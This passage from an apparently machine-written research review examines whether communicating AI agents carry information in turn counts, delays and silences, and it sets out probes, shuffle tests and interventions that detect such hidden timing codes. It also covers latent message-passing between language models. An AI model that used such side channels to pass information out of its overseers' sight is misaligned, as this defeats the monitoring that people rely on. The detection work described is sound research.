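| Blocked channel with memory | Replace every symbol with a placeholder but let agents remember earlier turns | Agents gain something from memory without messages | Run by Bouchacourt and Baroni |
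| Turn-count probe | Predict private information from the number of turns alone | The number of turns depends on that information | Run in quantum computing; a proposal for learned codes |
| Joint probe | Predict it from messages and turns together | The combination contains information that either record alone may lack | Proposal |
| Timing intervention | Change a delay or add a turn while keeping the messages the same | The partner reacts to the turns | Proposal |

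Blocking the channel throughout training shows whether agents can find a substitute for messages, but not whether agents with a working channel also signal through turn counts. To test that, researchers would have to disrupt the messages of a trained pair, which could impair the networks' performance because the inputs are unfamiliar.

In *Emergent Language in Open-Ended Environments*, Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024) made this kind of disruption more informative by limiting it to selected steps. In their Collectors game, two agents that cannot see each other have to reach targets before they expire. At each step, the researchers replaced the incoming message with every possible alternative and recorded the largest change in the agent's action probabilities. They then added noise to the messages only at steps where this change was large. This shortened the average game from 231.1 steps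 to 47.0, the same as with noise at every step. With noise only at the other steps, the average game lasted 256.4 steps. The agents therefore relied on messages only at particular steps.

A similar test for turns would replace each symbol with one from another game at the same turn. The networks would receive familiar symbols at the usual times, but the content would be wrong. If success stayed well above the 84.8% that agents achieved with neither messages nor memory, the agents would likely be using turn counts to communicate. A low score would be inconclusive, because false messages could lead an agent to ignore or misread a useful turn signal. Wolff and colleagues tested agents without memory and point out that, for agents with memory, researchers might also have to track how a changed message alters an agent's internal state over time.

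### A test borrowed from computer security

A program's running time can reveal a secret, for example if a calculation takes longer with some passwords than with others. Security researchers call this a timing side channel. *Time Protection*, a study of how to stop programs on a shared computer from leaking information to each other, gives a test that transfers easily to turn counts. *Time Protection* (2018) measures the leak as mutual information, the average number of bits that the observed time reveals about the secret. For a private fact X and a number of turns N, the formula has the same form as speaker consistency:

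I(X; N) = Σₓ Σₙ p(x, n) log₂ [p(x, n) / (p(x) p(n))]

where p(x, n) is the share of games with that combination. If X and N are unrelated, the true value is 0, but an estimate from a limited number of games will nearly always be higher. With 21 kinds of fruit and ten equally common game lengths, for example, 1,200 games would show about 0.1 bits by chance alone.

The test deals with this by shuffling. In the fruit and tools game, it would work as follows:

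1. Record whether tool 1 has a round end (X) and the number of turns (N) in each game.
2. Estimate I(X; N).
3. Reassign the turn counts to games at random, which removes any real connection, and estimate the information again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 100 times and use the results to find the range that 95% of estimates would fall in if there were no connection.
5. Report a connection only if the original estimate lies above that range.

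In one experiment in *Time Protection*, one program leaked 0.79 bits to another through the part of the operating system they shared. Protection cut the leak to 0.0006 bits. That was still above the limit of 0.0001 from the shuffled data, but the researchers treat anything below 0.001 bits as closed or negligible. They also warn that sampled data can never prove that there is no leak. The result also depends on what researchers choose to compare. *Rosita++* (2021) notes that a related test can miss a leak that different inputs or more measurements would expose. Likewise, a test for round ends could miss a code about blades.

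Comparing average game lengths would be simpler, but it would miss codes that leave the average unchanged. Suppose the game always takes three turns if X is 0, and takes either two or four with equal probability if X is 1. The average is three in both cases, yet the number of turns always reveals X, so I(X; N) is 1 bit. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) criticise some popular timing tools because they cannot detect a difference in spread between two distributions with the same mean. Their test compares the distributions at many points and lets the user set a minimum difference worth reporting. It has a version for data with only a few distinct values, which would suit turn counts.

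### A turn-count test in quantum computing

In *Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation*, Mohamed and Al-Kuwari (2026) ran a test of this kind on simulated quantum computations. A client sends a series of jobs to a powerful server and uses the results to decide whether to send another. Encryption makes the content of every job look random to the server, but the server can still count the jobs. Mohamed and Al-Kuwari prove that, in their model, this count contains everything the server can learn about the client's secret.

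The secret in their main experiment was one of ten possible settings of a physics problem, so the turn count could reveal at most 3.32 bits. They ran 200 sessions for each setting, estimated the mutual information between the setting and the count, and subtracted the average over 200 shuffles. The result was 1.24 bits. A classifier given only the count identified the setting in 34% of new sessions, compared with 10% by chance. The leak was statistically significant in 12 of 14 variations of the experiment, and in those 12 it ranged from 0.14 to 1.68 bits.

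Some settings took the client longer to solve than others, with averages ranging from 30 to 54 optimisation steps of 85 jobs each. This difference is a privacy leak even though the client was not deliberately signalling to the server. To show that two agents communicate, however, a researcher would also need evidence that the partner uses the count.

### Probing learned conversations

Either player can end the fruit and tools game, so the final number of turns depends on both. The last decision also comes too late for the partner to use. A fair turn-count probe of learning agents should therefore use only the turns before the partner's decision, and test whether their number predicts something the partner does not already know.

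Existing message probes do not separate information in the symbols from information in the number of turns. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a classifier to identify the fruit and the tools from all the symbols in a successful game. It identified the fruit correctly 37% of the time, compared with 5.8% for guesses based on how common each fruit was. The figures were 31% and 8.8% for tool 1, and 24% and 7.7% for tool 2. But the classifier processed the symbols in sequence, so it could also learn from the length of the conversation.

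This might help explain why the classifier could identify tool 1 from the Fruit Player's symbols alone in 23.3% of games, even though the Fruit Player never sees the tools. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that the cause could be correlations between fruits and tools, or that the Fruit Player could be asking something like questions. Another possibility is that the Tool Player's decision about when to pick affects how many symbols the Fruit Player sends. Researchers could check this by training the same classifier on the same games with every symbol replaced by the placeholder. Any accuracy above the baseline would have to come from the number of turns or from how the games were selected.

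Shuffling also needs care if agents play several rounds together, because rounds within a game are not independent. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *When Numbers Start Talking*, where they tested whether language-model agents' actions depended on numbers they had received. They shuffled whole message streams between games, keeping the order within each stream, and ran a control with random numbers from outside the agents. In single-round games, none of 53 tests found a connection between actions and these random numbers, while 21 of 60 found one with numbers sent by agents told to communicate. Their test concerns message content, but a test of turn counts could use games of random length as a similar control.

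### Two codes for one hidden bit

Two simple codes show why probing messages and turns separately is not enough. A sender knows a hidden bit X, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It takes one or two turns, sends a symbol M (0 or 1) on its last turn and then stops. Its partner can still act afterwards and has to name X.

In the plain turn code, the sender takes one turn if X is 0 and two if X is 1, and it chooses M by tossing a coin. A probe given only M predicts X correctly half the time, so it recovers 0 bits. A probe given only the number of turns, N, is always correct and recovers 1 bit, as does a probe given both M and N.

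In the mixed code, the sender again tosses a coin for M, but then chooses N so that X is the exclusive-or of M and the parity of N. Parity is 1 if N is odd and 0 if N is even. The exclusive-or of two bits is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

| Hidden bit X | Message M | Turns N | Parity of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each row occurs in a quarter of games. If M is 0, X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true if M is 1, so

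I(X; M) = 4 × ¼ × log₂ [¼ / (½ × ½)] = 0 bits

The calculation for N is identical, so the turn-count probe also finds nothing. But each combination of M and N occurs with only one value of X:

I(X; M, N) = 4 × ¼ × log₂ [¼ / (½ × ¼)] = 1 bit

The joint probe must be able to represent this interaction. Logistic regression, a common classifier, cannot do this because it adds up a separate contribution from each input, so it would give a probability of 50% in every game. A small neural network or a table of the four combinations would work.

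Interventions also give different results for the two codes. The next table shows these results for a partner that reads each code perfectly, with the symbol 0 as the placeholder in the blocked channel.

| Test | Plain turn code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with messages only | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Probe with turns only | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Joint probe | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Message Effect | 0 | 0.69 |
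| Change N, keep M | Partner's answer changes | Partner's answer changes |
| Block the channel after training | Success stays at 100% | Success falls to 50% |

With the mixed code, a researcher who sees a high Message Effect and a sharp fall in success could wrongly conclude that the agents communicate through symbols alone. Only the joint probe and the change in N show that turns matter too. The exclusive-or code is artificial, but agents do learn codes that need both kinds of information, such as the round-dependent symbols in Task & Talk.

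### When length follows difficulty

A turn-count probe can also find information that no partner uses. In the game studied by Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017) in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, a sender saw a photograph of a mammal and a receiver had written descriptions of 60 mammals. The two exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, and the receiver decided when to stop and name the animal. In tests with familiar mammals, the receiver's first choice was correct 86.0% of the time, and its top six included the correct animal 96.6% of the time.

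The researchers then trained a separate image classifier to estimate how hard each mammal was to recognise. Harder mammals led to longer conversations, with a correlation of −0.81 (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) between the classifier's score for a mammal and the average length of conversations about it. The receiver was more accurate in shorter conversations. With familiar mammals, it tended to stop once further messages no longer made it more certain.

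A probe given only the number of rounds could therefore probably identify the mammal more often than chance, but this would not be evidence of a turn-based code. The sender had no memory, so it could not count the rounds. The receiver chose when to stop, so the count gave it no new information. Evtimova and colleagues found that pairs performed much worse if only the receiver learned, so the messages did matter.

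One remedy is to shuffle turn counts only among games of similar difficulty, which removes any connection due to difficulty alone. But this could hide a real code. In the fruit and tools game, a round-ended tool is hard to judge without seeing the fruit. The Tool Player may continue because it is unsure, and the Fruit Player may still learn about the tool from that decision. The difficulty would then be the source of the signal, so correcting for it statistically would remove both.

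### Changing the turns

You can find out whether a partner uses the number of turns by changing it. In the earlier toy game with a cutter and a spoon, a simple example, the Tool Player continues only if tool 1 is the cutter, so the Fruit Player is right whenever it gets to pick.

Suppose a researcher forces the Tool Player to continue when tool 1 is the spoon. The Fruit Player has the same inputs as before, so it still picks as though tool 1 were the cutter and is now wrong every time. If continuing had been unrelated to the tools, the Fruit Player's accuracy would have been about the same in natural and forced games. The gap of 100 percentage points therefore measures how much its success depended on the Tool Player's choice.

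The same test would work in the full fruit and tools game, although the gap would probably be smaller. It would also help determine whether memory helps because of turn signals or because the network processes its own input again, which the success scores did not settle. The Fruit Player's network runs the same number of times in natural and forced games, so extra computation could not explain a difference between them.

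If the channel were open, the researcher would have to choose which symbol to send with a forced turn. Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks produce a symbol even when they pick a tool, but the partner never receives it, so training has not given that symbol a use. Delivering the same familiar symbol in the natural and forced games would be safer.

Another option is to insert an empty turn for each agent, on which it continues and sends only the placeholder. The new total should be one that occurs in ordinary games, since a network might fail on an eighth turn because it has rarely seen one. An empty turn also gives an agent with a memory more time to process its input, which could itself change the agent's behaviour. The result is therefore convincing only if the change matches a prediction, such as a switch from tool 1 to tool 2 when the count goes from two to four.

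Precise predictions are easiest when the code is already known. In Eger and Gruss's hand-written Hanabi code, a player acts in one of the first five time slots to tell the partner which of its five cards to play. Moving an action from the second slot to the third should make the partner play its third card instead of its second. Eger and Gruss used a less selective test, in which they shortened every turn.

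### Playing against a copy

When Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced one agent with a copy of the other, success fell to 67% with familiar fruits and 65% with new ones. Pairs trained without a channel did better, so the agents may have been misreading signals rather than just missing them.

This self-play test cannot distinguish a mismatch between two private sets of symbols from a mismatch between two private rules about when to continue, because either would lower the score. Playing against a copy could also put the networks in situations that never occurred in training.

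Another test suggests that the symbols, at least, were different. Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a probe on games in which agent A had the fruit and agent B had the tools. It identified the fruit 42% of the time in new games with the same roles, but only 6.8% when the agents swapped roles, close to the 6.4% baseline. The researchers excluded games in which either agent sent no message, because conversation length might have affected the result. The remaining conversations could still differ in length, so this reduced the influence of length but did not remove it.

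Self-play between agents trained with a memory and a blocked channel would isolate the effect of turns much better, because those agents have no symbols to misread. A clear drop from their usual 88.5% would suggest that the two agents had different rules for continuing. Pairs with neither a channel nor a memory could serve as a control. In those pairs, the Fruit Player always continued and the Tool Player always picked, so replacing one agent with a copy of the other should make little difference.

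## Which game designs invite or prevent turn-based codes?

A turn-based code requires an agent whose decision to continue or stop depends on what it knows, and a partner that can notice that decision in time to act on it. The rules of a game affect both. Researchers have varied agents' memory, the number of turns, control over stopping, the option of silence and the training reward, usually for reasons unrelated to turn counting. No published study appears to compare how often turn-based codes emerge under these choices, so one mostly has to infer their effects from the rules.

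### Taking away memory

In Task & Talk, the answerer's symbols at first meant different things in different rounds. Kottur and colleagues stopped this by resetting the answerer's internal state in every round, while the questioner kept its memory. In the same step, they cut the answerer's vocabulary from 12 symbols to four. Agents in all three versions of the game in the table eventually scored perfectly on the training objects, but their scores on new objects differed widely.

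| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Both properties right, new objects | At least one right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | On | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | On | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Off | 74.4% | 94.9% |

After a reset, the answerer has only the object and the latest question, so it cannot treat the second round differently from the first. Asking the same question twice therefore gives the questioner no new information. Each answer is one of four symbols and can identify only one of four values, so the questioner has to ask two different questions to find two properties. The agents settled on one question for colour, one for shape and one for style. The questioner did not always ask in the order the task required, but it still had a memory and could rearrange the answers at the end. Most of the remaining errors seem to have come from the answerer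 giving wrong answers to the right questions.

Kottur and colleagues changed memory and vocabulary together, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the rise from 38.5% to 74.4%. The smaller vocabulary alone would not have ruled out a round-dependent code. Two answers from four symbols can form 16 pairs, and there are 16 combinations of two values, so an answerer with memory could still have given each combination its own pair.

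Removing memory also made little difference in the fruit and tools game, about half a percentage point with the channel open. Bouchacourt and Baroni nevertheless object to language emerging as a substitute for memory. People remember what others have said and still need to talk, so agents that exchange messages only because they would otherwise forget are a poor model of how language began. This objection is serious for anyone studying language evolution but matters less to an engineer who wants a readable log. It also applies only loosely to Task & Talk. The questioner there has never seen the object and needs the answers whether or not the answerer remembers giving them, so resetting the answerer's memory changed only the form of the code.

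Removing agents' memory reliably prevents them from counting turns only if their messages cannot carry the count. Otherwise, one agent could send "1", its partner could reply with "2", and so on. With ten symbols, a pair with no memory could track ten turns this way and base its choices on the count.

### Limiting the number of turns

Cao and colleagues first gave their negotiating agents a fixed limit of ten turns, and found that this favoured whoever moved first. Agent A acts on the odd turns and agent B on the even ones. On turn 9, A can demand nearly everything. B can accept on turn 10 or make a counter-offer that A will never get the chance to accept, which leaves both with nothing. A therefore does best to wait until turn 9 to make a serious offer. This is equivalent to the ultimatum game from economics, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it.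 Cao and colleagues call the waiting policy "degenerate", but their objection concerns bargaining power rather than signalling.

They fixed the problem by drawing each game's turn limit at random, from 4 to 10, using a truncated Poisson distribution with a mean of 7. If 7 is the mean before truncation, fewer than 9% of games allow a tenth turn. An agent that saves its offer for turn 9 will usually find the game already over. B also has less reason to accept a bad offer on any earlier turn, since there may well be time for another.

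The round-end rule doesn't require the players to know when the game will end. The Fruit Player can use the signal on turn 3 if it moves first and on turn 4 if the Tool Player does. Both turns fall within the shortest limit that Cao and colleagues used, so adding the same random limit to the fruit and tools game would not affect the rule.

A longer count would fail more often, since an agent could reach turn 7 in about 55% of games under the same assumed distribution. Random limits therefore make long codes unreliable without affecting short ones. To disrupt the round-end rule, a designer would sometimes have to end the game after two or three turns, which would also cut off ordinary conversations.

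Fixing the number of turns and removing the choice to stop, as in Task & Talk, prevents turn-based codes more thoroughly, but it makes easy cases take as long as hard ones. Evtimova and colleagues wanted conversations to adapt to their subject, and they point out that people playing twenty questions also take longer over difficult objects.

### Letting only one agent stop

In Evtimova and colleagues' mammal game, only the receiver can end the conversation. The sender therefore cannot use the number of turns to convey anything about the photograph, and the receiver has to rely on the sender's messages.

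The receiver could still signal its uncertainty to the sender by choosing to continue. A sender with a memory might respond to a fifth request with a finer detail than it gave to the first. Evtimova and colleagues removed the sender's memory so that every message would be a response to the one just before it, which also prevents the sender from counting requests. The sender could still get some information about the round, because the receiver has a memory and could mark the round in its own messages. The receiver's opening message is also the same in every game, so the sender can recognise the first round unless the receiver later repeats that message. The meaning of a symbol could therefore still depend on its position, as it did in Task & Talk.

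In the toy game with the cutter and the spoon, the best turn-based code succeeded 75% of the time when the channel was blocked and either player could pick. This rule lowers that to 50%. If only the Tool Player can pick, the Fruit Player has to continue whatever its fruit is, so its partner learns nothing from this. The result is the same if only the Fruit Player can pick. In the full fruit and tools game, a Tool Player with sole control would probably succeed about 85% of the time with a blocked channel, as it did when neither agent had a memory.

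With an open message channel, the player who decides whether to continue could still use that decision as a signal, and its partner could answer with a symbol. Giving one player sole control over continuing prevents its partner from signalling through the turn count. The player in control can still signal this way unless the designer also removes the partner's memory and the symbols do not reveal the round.

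Giving only one role the power to stop would make the game asymmetric and the conversation less natural. Bouchacourt and Baroni designed their game to be fully symmetric because they regard symmetry as a crucial feature of human conversation.

### Deciding whose turn it is

*Neural Agents Struggle to Take Turns in Bidirectional Emergent Communication* found that agents that must work out for themselves when to speak do not reliably learn to take turns, even though doing so would improve their performance.

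The agents often failed to learn even a rule about who speaks when, which is simpler than a code in which the timing also carries information about a fruit or a tool. This counts against the idea that agents easily develop timing codes. Each agent has to adjust to a partner whose timing keeps changing because the partner is adjusting too.

Agents learned faster when the researchers imposed turn-taking, and the study suggests this could be because turn-taking makes conversations easier to interpret. A designer who imposes it to help agents exchange messages also solves the hardest part of creating a turn-based code, because a partner's continuation becomes a clear event at a predictable time.

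The alternative is to let both agents act at every step. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* uses a game in which two agents each send a symbol and act at each of exactly ten steps. Neither can pass the turn or end the game. But one of the seven symbols stands for silence, so the agents could still signal through when they stay silent.

### The option and the cost of silence

Many multi-agent systems include a gate that decides at each step whether an agent sends a message. In IC3Net, for example, a small network makes this decision from the agent's internal state. REINFORCE trains this choice along with the agent's other actions. If the gate's decision depends on what the agent knows, an absent message can carry information, as a null message does between computers.

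In practice, agents with a gate rarely use silence unless they are penalised for sending messages. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a game called Secret. Five agents choose among 20 actions for 20 steps, and only one action earns a reward. One agent knows which action it is and needs to tell the other four only once.

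Agents without a gate sent 76 messages each per game. With a gate like IC3Net's, the informed agent sent about 64, and the uninformed agents sent about 46 each even though they had no secret to share. When Vijay and colleagues added a penalty for each message, the informed agent sent about 6.5 and the uninformed agents sent none. The uninformed agents' average reward fell slightly, from 17.9 to 17.1.

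Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, found the same pattern in harder tasks. They tested agents in two battles from the video game StarCraft II and in Hallway, where the agents must reach their goals at the same time. With a gate but no penalty, the agents sent 93% to 98% of the messages they could have sent. Zuo and colleagues explain that a shared, delayed reward makes it hard to trace any benefit back to one withheld message.

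A gate that is nearly always open can't convey much by its timing. If an agent sends a fraction q of its possible messages, the pattern of messages and gaps carries at most

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per opportunity on average. The table applies this formula to the rates that Zuo and colleagues report.

| Task | Messages sent, gate only | Upper limit for timing | Messages sent, gate and penalty | Upper limit for timing |
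|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 1o_10b_vs_1r | 93% | 0.37 bits | 26% | 0.83 bits |
| Hallway | 98% | 0.14 bits | 43% | 0.99 bits |
| StarCraft 1o_2r_vs_4r | 94% | 0.33 bits | 34% | 0.92 bits |

These figures are upper limits, and nobody measured how much information the timing conveyed. But they show that penalising messages has an awkward side effect. The penalty makes agents quieter, which leaves more room for a code made of silences. It also gives them a reason to use one, since silence avoids the penalty.

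The high message rates without a penalty are only moderate evidence against timing codes, because those agents had no reason to stay silent and could already put anything they needed to pass on in their messages. In several of the systems that Vijay and colleagues tested, each message was a list of dozens of numbers, so the agents had little reason to convey more through timing. The agents that developed the round-end rule had no such alternative. Continuing was also a decision about the task itself, and it directly affected their score.

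Penalties also have drawbacks. Vijay and colleagues found that agents may stop sending messages at the start of training, before the messages mean anything. They prevented this by dropping the penalty in half of the training games and telling the agents whether it applied. In the first StarCraft battle in the table, the penalty lowered the average win rate from 89% to 67%, although the results varied widely between runs.

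Zuo and colleagues teach agents to cooperate before teaching them to be quiet. They first train a team with unlimited messages, then train an estimator to predict how much the team would lose if a given message went missing. They use the estimator to suppress low-value messages while keeping the agents' behaviour close to the original. This cut the rates to 6%, 2% and 23%, with win rates of 77%, 97% and 81%. When messages are this rare, a partner could learn to take silence as "nothing important to report". In Hallway, the arrival of a message could mean "go now", whatever it contained. Zuo and colleagues did not test either possibility.

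Some gates follow a fixed rule. Kaman (2026), in *When to Communicate*, describes IC3Net's gate as erratic during training and replaces it with a comparison of the agents' beliefs. Each agent's network produces a probability distribution over eight categories, and one agent sends to another only if their distributions differed by more than a threshold on the previous step. In a hunt for a stationary prey on a small grid, IC3Net succeeded more often than the new rule at every threshold, but on a larger grid, the best threshold raised success from 31% to 42%.

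Kaman's rule makes the timing easier for people to understand, but the timing still carries information. A message arrives only when two agents disagree, so the receiver can infer from its arrival that its partner believes something different. Because the rule has to compare both agents' beliefs before either has sent anything, it gives the receiver a fact about its partner that the receiver could not have worked out alone.

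How a system handles missing messages also affects whether agents can use silence as a signal. Vijay and colleagues normally fill the gap with zeros, which the receiving network can recognise. In one version, they repeat the last message instead, to help the receiver retain it. This also hides most silences, because the receiver cannot tell a gap from a message sent twice. Repeating messages is therefore a simple way to weaken a code based on gaps, although a change in the message still shows that the partner has spoken.

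### Rewarding messages directly

Designers can also encourage agents to use messages instead of obstructing the alternatives. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* explains why agents may need this encouragement. Early in training, a speaker's symbols are close to random, so the listener does best to ignore them, and the speaker then has no reason to improve them. Decisions to continue or stop have an advantage at this stage because they affect the score before any agent has learned to interpret them.

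The researchers add two terms to the quantity that training minimises, which is called the loss. The first rewards positive signalling. For a message m and the speaker's history x, it is

L = −λH(m) + (H(m | x) − H*)²

H(m) is the uncertainty about which symbol the speaker will send, averaged over all situations, and H(m | x) is the uncertainty that remains once the history is known. The weight λ sets the importance of using a variety of symbols. Maximising the difference between the two uncertainties led to poor solutions, so the method aims for a target H*, typically about half the highest possible uncertainty, which leaves some randomness in the speaker's choices.

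If the sexton always shows one lantern and signals by when he leaves the tower, his H(m) is 0, so he would improve his loss by varying the lanterns. But the formula does not include his departure time, so he could keep that code while adding one that uses the lanterns. The lantern code need not be about the army. If he showed one lantern on odd turns and two on even turns, the symbols would vary and would depend entirely on his history, which includes the number of turns so far. The loss would reward this code even though it only shows whether the turn is odd or even.

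The second term rewards positive listening. It compares the listener's probabilities for each action with a prediction made from the same history after every message has been set to zero:

L = −Σₐ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

Here π is the listener's policy, π̄ is the prediction, and x′ is the history without the messages. If Revere relies only on the lanterns, the prediction gives each route a probability of ½, and the loss is −(½ + ½) = −1. If he counts turns, the prediction matches his actual choice and the loss is 0.

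Revere would therefore score better with a pure lantern code, but he cannot establish one alone. As long as the sexton's departure also matches the route, the number of turns predicts what Revere will do, even if he has switched to reading the lanterns, so his loss stays at 0. It falls only if the sexton stops varying the departure, and the sexton's own loss does not encourage that. The two terms are thus more likely to add messages to an existing turn-based code than to replace it.

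The two terms could work better early in training, by making messages useful before a turn-based code has formed. The researchers present them as a way to get communication started and warn that most policies that maximise them earn little reward. In a grid world where agents search for treasure, agents trained with both terms performed better and learned to communicate more consistently. The researchers do not report whether turns carried any of the information.

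The listening term may also unintentionally encourage turn counting. The prediction π̄ comes from the listener's own network, which is trained to reproduce its usual choices from histories with the messages blanked out. In a game where the partner's turns are informative, this regularly trains the network to use that information.

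## Does message content do the work in language-model agents?

In 2026, several research groups tested whether language-model agents use the content of each other's messages. None of these studies shows agents signalling by turn count, and no published experiment appears to show them developing a code made of turns or delays.

The closest evidence comes from *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, in which Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) tested 150 people and a range of models on a two-player version of the card game The Mind. On level n, each player gets n cards from a deck numbered 1 to 100, and the pair must play all their cards in ascending order without communicating. There are no turns, so a player with a high card waits, and that waiting gives the other player a clue about the card.

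One of the partner programs waited half a second for each step between the last card played and its own lowest card. If the last card was 30 and its lowest was 50, it waited ten seconds. A player who knows this rule and has seen nothing happen for five seconds can infer that the partner holds no card between 30 and 40. A strategy of drawing such inferences from silence best fitted the behaviour of both people and the strongest models. These models matched or beat people's success rate but did not adapt efficiently to a partner's pace.

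Language models can therefore treat waiting as evidence, although Yang and colleagues found that performance depended on how the prompt represented time. But The Mind has no message channel that agents could bypass, and people wrote the timing rules their partners followed. Other work on delays is less relevant. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), mutual cooperation fell and then rose again as delays grew, but the researchers set the delays, so they carried no information about what an agent knew. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that stating the elapsed time did not bring most models' decisions about using tools closer to people's.

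### Four messages for the same problem

Many of the 2026 experiments on content concern latent communication, in which a model passes on its internal numbers instead of text. As a language model reads, it stores lists of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache, so it can refer back to them. In the LatentMAS system, one or more copies of a model work on a problem for a fixed number of steps without writing text. A final copy then receives their cache and writes the answer.

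The final copy can also see the problem, so a higher score does not prove that it learned anything from the cache. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, compared four settings.

| Setting | What the receiver gets | What the gap from the real message measures |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Only its own input | The total effect of the message |
| Message from another example | The sender's message about a different problem in the same test set, of about the same length | The value of content about this problem |
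| Self-generated message | A message that the receiver makes for itself with the same amount of computation | The value of having a separate sender |
| Real message | The sender's message about this problem | – |

If U is the share of problems the receiver solves in each setting, the total effect splits into two parts:

U(real) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(real) − U(other)]

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of this type, and the second is the effect of the message being about the right problem. The next table gives both effects in percentage points for two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

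| Task | Model | Problems × runs | Total effect | Any message | Right content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

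On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, receiving a message about another problem lowered the 4B model's score by 6.17 points, and having the right content raised it by 5.17. These effects nearly cancel, so messages seemed to make almost no difference overall. The 95% intervals for both effects exclude zero.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the same model gained 15.00 points, but it would still have gained 8.33 if every message had been about a different problem. The other 6.67 points are the effect of message content, with an interval of 0.42 to 12.50. That effect amounts to only four problems, since the test used 60 problems and one run. For the 8B model, the interval for the content effect includes zero.

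A message about another problem could still contain something useful for any maths problem, such as a general approach, and the formula counts this under "any message".

The results with self-generated messages show that useful content doesn't have to come from a partner. On GSM8K, the 4B model did 2.00 points worse with the real message than with one it had written itself, although the interval includes zero. On MATH-500, the 8B model did 10.00 points better with the real message (interval 2.50 to 20.00), and Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value. But the benefit is very unlikely to have come from information about the problem, because the sender's messages about other problems worked nearly as well.

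### When the receiver needs the information

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger test of LatentMAS, with 500 questions and five runs per condition. On GSM8K, they estimated the effect of the right content at 1.52 points for the 4B model (90% interval 1.08 to 1.96) and 0.00 for the 8B model (−0.98 to 0.98). Their questions differed from Zhang and Emu's, but their estimates rest on 2,500 answers per condition, compared with 300 and 120 in the earlier comparison. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the content effect was reliably smaller than the 2.8-point gain that LatentMAS's designers had reported.

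The results were very different when the receiver lacked essential information. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up signal word, and the receiver had to choose the name that went with a given word. With the real message, Qwen3-8B was right every time. With a message about irrelevant pairs, it was right 23% to 25% of the time, which is about chance. With a message from another question, it was right only 11% of the time because it was clearly using the content, giving the answer that fitted the other question in about 64% of cases.

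A message adds little if the receiver can manage without it, as in the matrix games, where both agents could see the rewards. But a receiver that needs the message does not always benefit from its content. Another system, C2C, translates one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. On the same task, its receiver did no better with the real message than with a message from a different question.

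Cheng and colleagues also show why silencing a channel is a poor test for language models, as it is for small trained networks. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, while replacing it with the cache from another question lowered it by 0.4. The receiver needed a normal-looking cache but depended very little on what it contained.

### An oracle that gains from noise

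Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, studied a different way of crediting messages. A helper model sends a receiver model either background knowledge as text or its own cache, translated by C2C, and the receiver then answers a multiple-choice question. On 742 science questions, the receiver in their largest main pair of models got 617 right alone, 645 with the text and 598 with the cache.

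The correctly answered questions differed across the three cases. An oracle that picked a correct answer whenever any of the three was correct would have scored 670, 53 more than the receiver alone. Such an oracle is impossible in practice because it would need the answers in advance, but researchers use scores like this to argue that different systems have complementary knowledge.

To see how much of the gain required real messages, Li and colleagues gave the receiver two control inputs with no information about the answer: the same question with its options shifted by one place, and the question with a message written for a different question. An oracle can gain more when an input changes more answers, so the researchers resampled the results until the controls changed as many answers as the real messages did.

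An oracle using the control answers achieved 0.761 of the real oracle's gain, or about 40 of the 53 questions. The median across seven combinations of models and benchmarks was also 0.761, with a 95% interval of 0.676 to 0.885. When the researchers also matched how many changes fell on right and wrong answers, the median rose to 0.849.

An oracle can gain from noise. If a receiver is wrong on 90 four-option questions and switches to another option at random each time, it will be right on about 30 of them. Those 30 count towards the oracle's gain, but any harm done on other questions is left out.

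The figure of 0.761 describes the oracle's gain. Li and colleagues warn that it does not separate the part due to content from the rest, so it does not show that three quarters of the benefit of messages is unrelated to content. Ordinary accuracy is more informative. The receiver got 28 more questions right with the helper's text but only seven more with a message written for another question, so most of the benefit depended on having the right message. The helper's text produced more right answers than the mismatched message in six of the seven combinations, by between one and 30 questions. In the seventh, the mismatched message produced 130 right answers and the helper's text 126.

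### Replacing messages between diffusion models

Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a masked answer and fills it in over several passes, so a message can reach it while the answer is still changing. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that compresses one model's internal state into four lists of 128 numbers and feeds them to another model. They trained it on labelled examples, so the agents did not develop this code themselves.

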